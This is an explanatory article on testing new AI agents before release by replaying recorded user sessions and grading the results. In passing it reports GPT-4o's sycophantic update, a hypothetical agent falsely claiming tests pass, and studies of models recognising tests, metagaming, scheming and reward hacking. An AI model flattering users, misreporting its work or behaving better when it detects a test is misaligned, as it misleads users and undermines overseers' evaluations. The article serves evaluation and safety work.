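# Replaying recorded user sessions to test a new AI agent before launch, and grading the results with small trained critics

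## What is a shadow replay?

A shadow replay is a test that a developer runs on a new AI agent before release. The developer takes recorded sessions of real users working with the current agent, puts the new agent into the same situations, and examines what it does. Users never see the new agent's output, and none of its actions reach a live system. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Web companies were already using the same idea a decade ago, sending copies of real requests to new versions of their software out of customers' sight.

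An agent here is a language model together with the harness, the software that lets it act. The model produces text, and the harness carries out any tool calls in that text (requests to open a file, run a command or search the web) and returns the results to the model, which then produces its next move. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. Changing the prompt or a tool can therefore create a different agent, even with the same model. The current agent is the one now serving users, and the candidate is the one up for release. A regression is anything the candidate does worse than the current agent.

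A session is the full record of one user's exchange with an agent, including the messages, the tool calls and their results. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations that an agent produces, either live or in a replay. Each session contains the current agent's trajectory, and a replay produces another to compare with it.

### A session and its replay

An invented session will serve as the example from here on. A programmer at a firm that imports invoices asks a coding agent to repair a date parser, the piece of code that turns written dates into a form the computer can sort. The session has twelve steps:

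1. The user writes that a test of the date parser fails, and asks for a fix.
2. The agent searches the firm's code for the parser.
3. It opens the parser's file.
4. It runs the tests. One fails: the parser turns 03/04/2026 into 4 March, and the test expects 3 April.
5. It opens the failing test.
6. It looks through the history of recent changes.
7. It asks the user whether all imported dates put the day first.
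8. The user answers that they do.
9. The agent edits the parser.
10. It runs the tests again, and all of them pass.
11. It describes the change and submits it for review.
12. The user merges the fix, which makes it part of the firm's code.

Some weeks later, the firm that built the agent has a candidate ready and wants to know whether it is safe to release. The firm first selects sessions to replay. Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent traffic so the sample resembles ordinary use. Because they draw individual messages, not whole conversations, a replay of the date-parser session can start at either the request in step 1 or the answer in step 8.

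If the draw lands on step 8, the developer keeps steps 1 to 8 and discards the rest. The kept steps are called the prefix, and the candidate takes over at the cut point. The prefix includes the current agent's searches and its question to the user, so a candidate that would never have asked about the order of day and month starts with the answer. A cut after step 1 would expose that weakness, because the candidate would have to do the whole job, but it would also give the candidate far more room to diverge from the recorded session.

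Next the candidate generates its own continuation. In a plain chat this is a single reply, but a coding agent may make dozens of tool calls before it replies to the user, each of which needs a result. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026), a proposal from two Oracle engineers, distinguishes a "mock" replay, in which a new model receives the recorded tool outputs, from a "live" replay, which runs the original plan again on real systems that have changed in the meantime. Neither suits the date parser example very well. In a mock replay, the test result from step 10 would still describe the current agent's edit, even if the candidate made a different one. In a live replay, the candidate would have nothing to repair, because the user has already merged a fix into the firm's code. The developer needs a copy of the code as it stood at the cut point, and for other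 tools perhaps a tool simulator, which is a model or program that returns plausible results in place of real ones.

After the replay, a grader assigns a score or a label to each trajectory. The grader can be a test suite, a person, an LLM judge or a critic. A test suite is quick and cheap, but it can reject a valid solution that its writer did not foresee. A person is slow and expensive, but the other graders are supposed to match human judgement. An LLM judge is a general language model that grades from a prompt, with no training for the task. A critic is a model trained to predict, from a trajectory, whether the work succeeded. Critics are usually much smaller than the agents they grade, which makes them attractive when there are more replays than anyone can read.

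Opinions differ on what the grader should look at. Vispute and Kadam would compare the two runs step by step, checking whether the new model drew the same conclusion from each tool result and reached the same verdict at the end. They have published a plan for testing this but no results yet. Anthropic advises developers, in most cases, to grade what the agent produced rather than its path, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not anticipate. That advice looks right for the date parser. A candidate that replaces the old parsing code with a call to a standard library function diverges from the recording immediately, but its fix may be better. However, some regressions exist only in the path. If the candidate skips step 10 and then tells the user that all tests pass, a grader that sees only the finished code will miss the false report, even if the code is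 perfect.

The last step is comparison across many sessions. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X completing prefixes from model Y's deployment. For a category of behaviour *c*, such as false claims about tests, they calculate *r<sub>c</sub>*(X → Y), the share of responses in which the grader finds that behaviour. They use it to forecast *r<sub>c</sub>*(X), the share after X is released. If the candidate makes false claims about tests in 12 of 10,000 replayed responses, the forecast is 12 in 10,000 after release. This forecast holds only as far as the candidate's future users bring it the same sort of work as the replayed sessions.

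### Live shadow runs, canaries, A/B tests and benchmarks

Software teams have other ways to try out a new version, which differ in whether users receive its output and whether the developer sees how users respond.

| Method | What the candidate works on | Do users receive its output? | Does the developer see them react to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow replay | Recorded sessions | No | No |
| Live shadow run | A copy of current traffic | No | No |
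| Canary release | Live requests from a small share of users | Yes, a few | Yes, usually for minutes or hours |
| A/B test | Live requests from one of two or more groups | Yes, one group | Yes, for days or longer |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks | No | No |

A shadow replay is most similar to a live shadow run. In a typical live run, as described in *Shadow tests*, part of Amazon's AWS documentation, the system copies incoming requests to the new version in real time but returns only the old version's responses. The developer may log the new version's responses for later study. Google's guide to deployment patterns for its cloud customers uses "shadow test" for both this method and the replay of captured traffic. The guide also warns that a shadow copy can have real effects, such as charging customers twice if a developer shadows an online shop's payment service without precautions.

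The choice between live and recorded traffic matters little for a single request, such as a price lookup, but it matters more for an agent. A live shadow run captures the current environment, so the candidate could start from the firm's code as it was when the programmer asked for help, and nobody would have to reconstruct it weeks later. With stored sessions, the developer can test any number of candidates on the same sessions, as often as needed. The conversation doesn't adapt to the candidate in either case. The programmer's answer in step 8 responds to the current agent's question, regardless of what the candidate asked.

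A canary release does expose users to the candidate. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, defines it as a "partial and time-limited deployment" along with an evaluation of the result. Limiting the deployment limits the damage. In the chapter's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, but it gets only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. In a canary release of the coding agent, a few programmers get the candidate's fixes in their own code, and the developer can see whether they merge the fixes, reject them or complain.

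An A/B test splits users in much the same way, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". But a canary is meant to catch a bad release quickly, while an A/B test is meant to establish which version serves users better. *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that an A/B test can take days to gather enough data for a statistically significant answer, while a canary rollout should finish within minutes or hours.

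Benchmarks, like replays, involve no live users. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for coding agents, consists of problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking those that already passed. The benchmark's builders choose the tasks and supply the means of scoring them, whereas a replay uses whatever tasks users brought, most of which have no answer key. The date parser is an exception because the user's complaint was itself a failing test.

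These methods are more like successive stages than alternatives. Google's guide recommends a shadow test followed by a gradual release to users. A replay can come even earlier, while the candidate is unfinished and a regression takes up only the developer's time.

### Replaying the current agent as a control

Suppose the developer replays the candidate on 1,000 sessions that, like the date parser session, ended with a merged fix. The current agent's fixes passed the tests in all 1,000, and the candidate's pass in 900. The candidate may be no worse than the current agent despite this gap.

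One reason is chance, since an agent's behavior can vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task three times out of four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The developer picked sessions in which the current agent had succeeded, but some of those successes were lucky, and the agent would fail some of the same tasks on a second try. The replay itself is another reason. The copied code may lack a package the programmer had installed, a simulated tool may return something odd, or the developer may run the model with settings slightly different from those used in the live product.

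To correct for this, the developer runs a same-agent replay, in which the current agent is run on its own recorded sessions from the same cut points and in the same simulated environment. If the current agent passes 905 of the 1,000 sessions in the replay, the candidate's 900 is no cause for alarm, but if it passes 990, the developer has a gap of nine percentage points to explain.

*Diffy* (2015), a tool for testing web services from Twitter (now X), uses the same control. It sends every request to three programs: the new code, the old code, and a second copy of the old code. Any difference between the two old copies must be noise from timestamps, random numbers or data that changed between calls. The company's announcement gives the example of a response that contains a random yes or no. The two old copies agree on half of all requests, and the new code differs from them on half of those,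 so checking each request separately would raise a false alarm on 25% of the traffic. Diffy therefore counts disagreements across all requests, and ignores a difference if the new and old code disagree about as often as the two old copies do.

An agent's replay has another source of error that Diffy's three live programs did not have, which is the difference between the replay and real use. Comparing a same-agent replay with the original record helps measure that difference. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study for general readers, describes this comparison as simulating the deployment of a model that is already deployed. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 complete prefixes from its own traffic and compared the resulting rates with those in that traffic. The model and users were the same on both sides, so any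 gap beyond chance had to come from the replay's surroundings, which caused most of the study's largest errors. They then gave GPT-5.4 prefixes from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, in the same surroundings to measure separately the effect of using prefixes from another model's conversations.

Even when the current agent's replay matches its own record well, that match is weaker evidence about how accurate the replay will be for a candidate that works differently. When recorded results help to answer tool calls, the current agent has an advantage because it tends to repeat calls whose results are on file. The candidate will make calls whose results are not in the record. Williams and colleagues observe that the original trajectory is less useful to a tool simulator when the new model takes a very different path.

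### No user reacts to a replayed output

In step 12 the programmer merged the current agent's fix. The candidate has no equivalent step, and the merge doesn't show whether the programmer would have accepted a different edit to the same file. Google's guide says that offline techniques such as simulation cannot confirm that a new version is an improvement, because no user interacts with it. The evaluator has to infer success from tests, from similarity to the work the user accepted, or from the assessment of a judge or critic.

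In a replay, it is harder to check even basic facts, such as whether the agent completed its task. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. The transcript may include a message that a flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A replay doesn't involve the real airline, so the reservation can exist only in a copy of the database, if the developer has built one.

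How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to find out. OpenAI's study counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. A grader can look for these in the response and the model's written reasoning without knowing how the user would have reacted. It is harder to judge whether the work would have satisfied the user. The candidate's fix to the date parser could pass every test, and the programmer could still reject it because it rewrites 400 lines to correct one or changes a function that another team relies on.

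A check after launch doesn't settle this by itself either. Williams and colleagues run the same graders on real traffic once a model is out and compare the rates with their forecast. This tests whether the replay predicted the graders' results in real use. If a grader misjudges success, it can make the same error before and after launch, and the forecast will still look very accurate.

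## Which regressions do benchmarks miss?

Developers run benchmarks and other prepared evaluations before they release an agent, but serious regressions still reach users. Williams and colleagues give three reasons: test suites cover too little of real use, their builders often choose prompts for their difficulty, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Replaying ordinary sessions should help with all three. Developers' own accounts of releases that went wrong suggest that replay would have caught some of those failures, but far from all.

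### Behaviour that nobody measured

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

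The update did well in offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and it launched the update because of the positive results. It monitored early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

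The A/B test had already tried the update on real users' questions, so realistic prompts alone would not have stopped the launch. A replay would probably have produced sycophantic replies too, but to notice them OpenAI would have needed a grader for sycophancy or an open-ended search for new behaviour, like the automated audit that Williams and colleagues run over their replays. A grader trained on user approval could easily have repeated the A/B test's mistake.

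Replaying a single reply can reveal flattery, but it also can't show a user growing dependent over several weeks. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the category closest to this growing dependence is emotional reliance, in which the model encourages harmful dependency. Their replay forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 32.1. The single-reply format may have contributed to that underestimate, though the study doesn't isolate its effect.

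*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a case similar to the testers' unease at OpenAI, in which a pre-release version of a real-time agent regressed. Reviewers' average impression score fell from 8.5 out of 10 on 116 recordings made before the decline to 3.9 on 78 recordings made at its worst point. Scores on nine groups of technical checks changed much less over the same period. Coherence dropped from 1.00 to 0.87, and the other eight stayed at or above 0.92. One person gave almost all the impression scores, so they are weak evidence of the regression's size. But a developer who saw only the technical checks would have had little reason to stop the release, and the people running this system kept the fault out of production.

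### Conditions outside the test

In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the wide variation in symptoms to three unrelated changes, each of which affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the history of each change.

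On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. A replay could have measured the loss on users' own tasks, but a recorded session doesn't show how long the user would have waited for a better answer.

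The change of 26 March is a better example of a regression that benchmarks miss. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour idle. It meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Suppose the programmer in the date-parser session waits two hours after step 7 to answer the agent's question. The agent then edits the parser and runs the tests, but keeps losing its record of why it chose that edit. Users said the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

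This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code themselves. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

A replay would have exposed the bug only if it reproduced the pause. If the developer gives steps 1 to 8 directly to the model, the code that clears old reasoning never runs, and the candidate looks fine. The replay would have to run the public version of the harness, simulate a two-hour gap, and continue for several turns afterwards. The sample would also need to include sessions with long gaps, which a developer might discard as untidy.

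On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of prepared tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Replaying recorded sessions with the new prompt would have applied the limits to real tasks, but a 3% drop is easy to mistake for run-to-run variation.

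Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the faults at first. Anthropic says that users who filed reports or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and introduce riskier changes gradually.

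Tests can also miss failures that appear when an agent runs for longer than it did in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents before restoring limited use. It now argues that evaluations should match real deployments in length as well as in their mix of tasks. Replays of an older agent's sessions may be too short, because earlier models tended to stop at obstacles where the long-running model kept going. A developer would have to let the new agent run far past the end of the recording.

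Benchmarks track some changes in live performance. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares an offline benchmark of automated code reviewers with an online one that follows their performance in real use. Precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct, had a correlation of 0.69 between the two. F1, which combines precision with the share of real problems found, had a correlation of −0.05, close to zero. The offline answer key was incomplete, so the benchmark sometimes counted a real problem as a false alarm. A developer could therefore reasonably trust one number from a benchmark run and ignore another.

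### Faults in the serving system

The software and hardware that deliver a model to users can break while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults from August and September 2025.

A routing error that began on 5 August sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than the average suggests.

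On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. New code for choosing the next token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, then triggered a hidden compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and small canary releases. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error, sees the program crash and corrects the line can still pass the final test. User reports led to the investigation, although Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations.

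A replay on separate research servers would have missed all three faults. Running it on the production servers would have helped, but not reliably. At its original rate, the routing error would have affected about eight of 1,000 replayed requests. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A replay that finished before 29 August could not have included the load-balancing change.

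Williams and colleagues had a version of this problem in their study. They sampled replies through a different pipeline from the one that served ChatGPT users, and they suspect this was the main reason their replay environment differed from production. They have since corrected it. Anthropic chose to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which can also catch faults that arise long after a release.

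### Prompts chosen because they are hard

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain no misbehavior, so evaluation builders have good reason to look for difficult prompts. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations, for example, use production prompts that previously led its models to misbehave.

Results on such prompts are a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 4.1% of the challenging prompts on violent wrongdoing, which covers help with violent crime. In real use the rate was 19.7 per 100,000 responses, or about 0.02%. That gap is harder to accept because the two rates don't always move in the same direction from one model to the next. These four cases come from a larger comparison by Williams and colleagues; each cell gives the older model's rate, then the newer one's.

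| Behaviour and release | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Replays, per 100,000 | Real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

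The challenging prompts showed a regression on violent wrongdoing, although the rate in real use fell. For hate, they showed the right direction of change. They missed an increase in extremism because neither model failed on any of the extremism prompts. That increase was about sixfold in real use, but the exact factor is unreliable because the earlier rate amounts to only one or two cases in a sample of about 200,000 conversations.

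Replays can miss regressions too. The rate of sexual content rose by two-thirds after release, although both the challenging prompts and the replay had predicted a fall.

One plausible reason benchmarks get the direction of a change wrong is that a set of past failures reflects the weaknesses of past models. A candidate can improve on those prompts but get worse on requests that earlier models handled well, and a random sample of sessions is more likely to include such requests. Random samples are worse than targeted tests at finding rare, severe failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still covers those risks with targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke a failure.

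### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it will after release. When OpenAI trained its o3 model against scheming in 2025, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. The company warned that the results might be confounded, because models were also getting better at recognising tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blames test recognition for the product regressions described above, so the evidence for this third cause comes mainly from experiments.

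The largest of these that involves replay is an experiment by Williams and colleagues on GPT-5.2. They collected the model's trajectories from ordinary ChatGPT use, replays of its own traffic, and traditional evaluations. The evaluations included tests for scheming and reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task), coding benchmarks, questions from the AIME mathematics competition, and a private question-answering set.

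The researchers used three measures. For evaluation detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified the whole trajectory as real use or a test. For verbalised awareness, a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. A second monitor checked for metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about oversight. Reasoning about what a grader would like to see counts as metagaming, even if it never mentions a test. OpenAI says in a post on metagaming that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

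| Source of trajectories | Approximate sample | Classified as a test | Verbalised awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 224,000* | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1,000 | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
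| OpenAI-Proof QA | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 810 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

*\*300,000 for verbalised awareness.*

GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of the traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of trajectories from either real use or replay. Much of that gap arises because GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it wrongly flagged mostly involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. AIME problems are exam questions, and recognising them as such needn't change how the model solves them.

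The figures on the model's reasoning are more worrying, though they depend heavily on the test. The 26.8% rate of verbalised awareness covers 15 scheming datasets, but nearly all the cases come from one dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation. The monitor found awareness in 43.68% of that dataset's roughly 6,000 trajectories and in none of the trajectories from eight other datasets. Williams and colleagues also had monitors estimate how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real use and 0.05 in replays. The monitors made these estimates by reading the model's reasoning, and the experiment did not compare the same model's behaviour with and without awareness.

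The close match between replay and real use is good evidence for the setting where it was measured. Each replay added only one new reply, from the same model that had written the originals, so there was very little artificial text to notice. The sample excluded conversations with file attachments and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A low recognition rate in single-turn chat doesn't establish a low rate in a long replay with tools. After the cut point in the date-parser session, the candidate may read dozens of simulated tool results, and any of them could look wrong.

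Work on fully simulated sessions gives some reason for concern. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested models in coding scenarios where another model invented the situation and the tool results. They then asked the tested model which of two transcripts, one simulated and one real, was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the simulation about half the time, but GPT-5.5 chose it 0.1% of the time. Running the sessions inside a real coding harness raised that to 3%, and repeatedly revising the simulator's output as well raised it to 9%.

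Many of those scenarios involved unusual events, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, which could reveal the test regardless of the tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started simulations from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each with its original. Even with the best single technique, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the simulation less than 20% of the time.

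A replay has an advantage because its prefix is real and the developer may have the original code and tool results. Williams and colleagues got close to an even split in a similar comparison when their simulator had such material. Also, a model that can pick out a simulation when asked won't necessarily become suspicious unprompted while working.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) proposes a more direct check for replays that continue real agent sessions. A judge compares the original session with other real sessions, then does the same for the continuation. Some real sessions look odd themselves, so the important figure is the gap between the two results. The design uses 90 continuations, and the comparison set includes real sessions in which the agent misbehaves, so that the judge can't treat bad behaviour as a sign of a test. If the date-parser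 session passes as real up to step 8 and its continuation doesn't, the developer can look for the problem after the cut point.

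## Which sessions should be replayed, and how many?

A replay measures how often the candidate fails on the replayed sessions. To forecast from that how often it will fail for all users, the developer has to know how it chose the sessions. The simplest method is a uniform draw, which gives everything eligible the same chance of selection. Williams and colleagues draw messages rather than sessions, so the date-parser session has two chances to enter the sample and a session with 40 user messages has 40. This works well for forecasting failures per response, because a long session also produces more responses after release. It works less well for questions about users, because a few people who talk to the agent all day can dominate the sample.

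### Oversampling and weights

Most ordinary sessions are easy, and a uniform draw spends most of its effort on them. Suppose 2% of coding sessions involve deleting files or changing a live database. A developer who worries about those replays 5,000 of them, plus 5,000 of the rest. The candidate does something destructive in 50 of the risky sessions and 5 of the ordinary ones. Simply pooling the two groups gives a failure rate of 0.55%, which is more than four times too high. The developer has to weight each group by its share of real use:

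0.02 × 50/5,000 + 0.98 × 5/5,000 = 0.00118, or about 0.12%

Five failures in ordinary sessions account for more than 80% of that figure. A uniform sample of 10,000 sessions would have contained about 12 failures and given a slightly more precise overall rate, but only about 200 of its sessions would have been risky, with perhaps two failures among them. Oversampling risky sessions here gives the developer a much better estimate of their failure rate and a slightly worse estimate of the overall rate. It improves the overall estimate too when nearly all the failures fall in the oversampled group.

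The correction works only if the developer knows each session's probability of selection. OpenAI's challenging prompts lack these probabilities, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against treating their error rates as typical of real use. Hard cases are still useful, as OpenAI found that improving a model on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production.

OpenAI also has a tool called LASER for finding conversations worth evaluating, which it describes as a combination of simple statistical classifiers and reasoning models. To get a rate from such a sample, a developer would have to record how likely the tool was to pick each conversation. Williams and colleagues use uniform draws for their published forecasts and suggest oversampling with a correction as future work.

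### Keeping test sessions out of training

The replayed sessions should be new to the candidate, to the critic and to whoever tuned the grader. A candidate trained on the date-parser session may have memorized the merged fix, and a critic trained on it may have memorized that the user merged it. If the developer rewrote a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human reviewers on 500 sessions, its agreement on those sessions will overstate its agreement on new ones.

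Splitting the data at random doesn't prevent this, especially when the developer samples individual turns. A prefix ending at step 8 also contains all the earlier steps, so the whole session has to go on one side of the split. Even then, information can leak between sessions in several ways.

A split by date puts every test session after the last training session. Without it, the developer might hold out the date-parser session but train on one from the following week in which the agent opens the repaired parser to add a feature, so the candidate would already have seen the answer. OpenAI had a similar worry after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August 2026.

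Splitting sessions by date puts the same people in both the training and test sets. If the programmer merges almost everything without reading it, a critic can learn to recognise his writing style and predict success whenever he appears. It will look accurate on his later sessions without having learned anything about code. Splitting by user prevents this by keeping all of each person's sessions in the same set.

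But his colleague may work on the same invoice importer, and a split by user could put her sessions in the training set and his in the test set. The candidate would then have learned the layout of the code, and the critic might have learned that fixes to this project usually pass. Putting all sessions from a repository (a project's store of code and its history) in the same set prevents this.

These stricter splits may understate how well the candidate will do, because they test it only on users absent from the training data, whereas after release it will mostly serve existing users, many of them in familiar repositories. A split by date comes closest to release conditions. The other two are better for finding out whether a critic has learned something that carries over to new customers. The same reasoning applies to machine-generated tests. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks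 (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it generated half the prompts with an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

### What consent and privacy rules leave out

OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. That permission can also make the same conversations eligible for training, so a developer who replays them needs a record of which were used for training and which for replay.

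Williams and colleagues narrow the pool further by excluding Temporary Chats (which don't appear in the user's history), the API (through which other companies' software uses the models), and traffic from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, and Codex. They also exclude conversations with file attachments because the processing pipeline can't yet handle them. Before any evaluation, software removes account-linked identifiers and identifiable information, and the researchers publish only aggregate rates.

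These rules would probably exclude the date-parser session, since it comes from a programmer using a coding agent at work. The resulting rates apply to individuals chatting without attachments, which is roughly what Williams and colleagues claim. Weighting can't correct for an excluded group, because that group has no results to weight. People may also choose Temporary Chat because a subject is sensitive, in which case the sample would contain too little of the material a safety team most wants to see.

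Removing personal details is harder for a coding agent than for a chatbot. For example, if software strips customers' names and dates from invoice files, a date parser may have no dates to parse. For its coding replays, OpenAI used its own employees' work instead. Williams and colleagues sampled about 120,000 Codex trajectories uniformly from the employee traffic for which they had the full state of the code.

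The GPT-6 Astra replay used 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Each task had to include at least one tool call, and OpenAI had to be able to recover both the conversation and the workspace. Rules like these probably favour self-contained work over tasks that depend on outside services. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because its employees' work differs from its customers'.

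### How recent the sessions should be

A sample from several months covers more kinds of use, including seasonal ones, while a sample from last week is closer to the sessions the candidate will handle. Williams and colleagues chose the long window and later had doubts about it. They compared how much each behaviour's rate varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed from one model to the next. For the median behaviour, the weekly variation was larger. The switch of model mattered more only among the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile.

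A developer could therefore easily mistake an unusual week for a regression. The usual error bars reflect sample size but not changes in what people ask, so they don't prevent this mistake. In the GPT-5.4 study, the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026 and the check against real use began on 12 March, when even the newest prefix was almost six weeks old.

The researchers conclude that the most recent traffic may give better forecasts, but they acknowledge that their comparison is weakened because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings while each model was in service. If those changes caused much of the weekly variation, fresher conversations would help less than they appeared to in the comparison.

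An unusual week of sessions distorts a comparison between two agents less if both replay the same sessions. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged actions at severity 3 or above, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra on 34 of the 54,218 tasks and Sol on 73. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, the counts would typically differ by about 10, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 39. The comparison still applies only to the kind of work in those tasks.

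### How many sessions are enough

If the candidate fails on a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent replays is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so a developer who sees no failures can put a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*N* on the true failure rate. For 200,000 replays, the bound is about 1.5 failures per 100,000 sessions.

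| Sessions replayed | 95% upper bound if no failure appears | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 per 100,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 200,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 | 86% | 2% |
| 700,000 | 0.43 per 100,000 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 per 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 30,000,000 | 0.01 per 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

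Of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, 14 occurred in fewer than 60 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in real use. A small developer that replayed 5,000 sessions, as in the first row, would find fewer than three cases of each on average, too few to tell whether the rate had doubled. A replay of that size is better suited to common failures, such as fixes that don't pass the tests.

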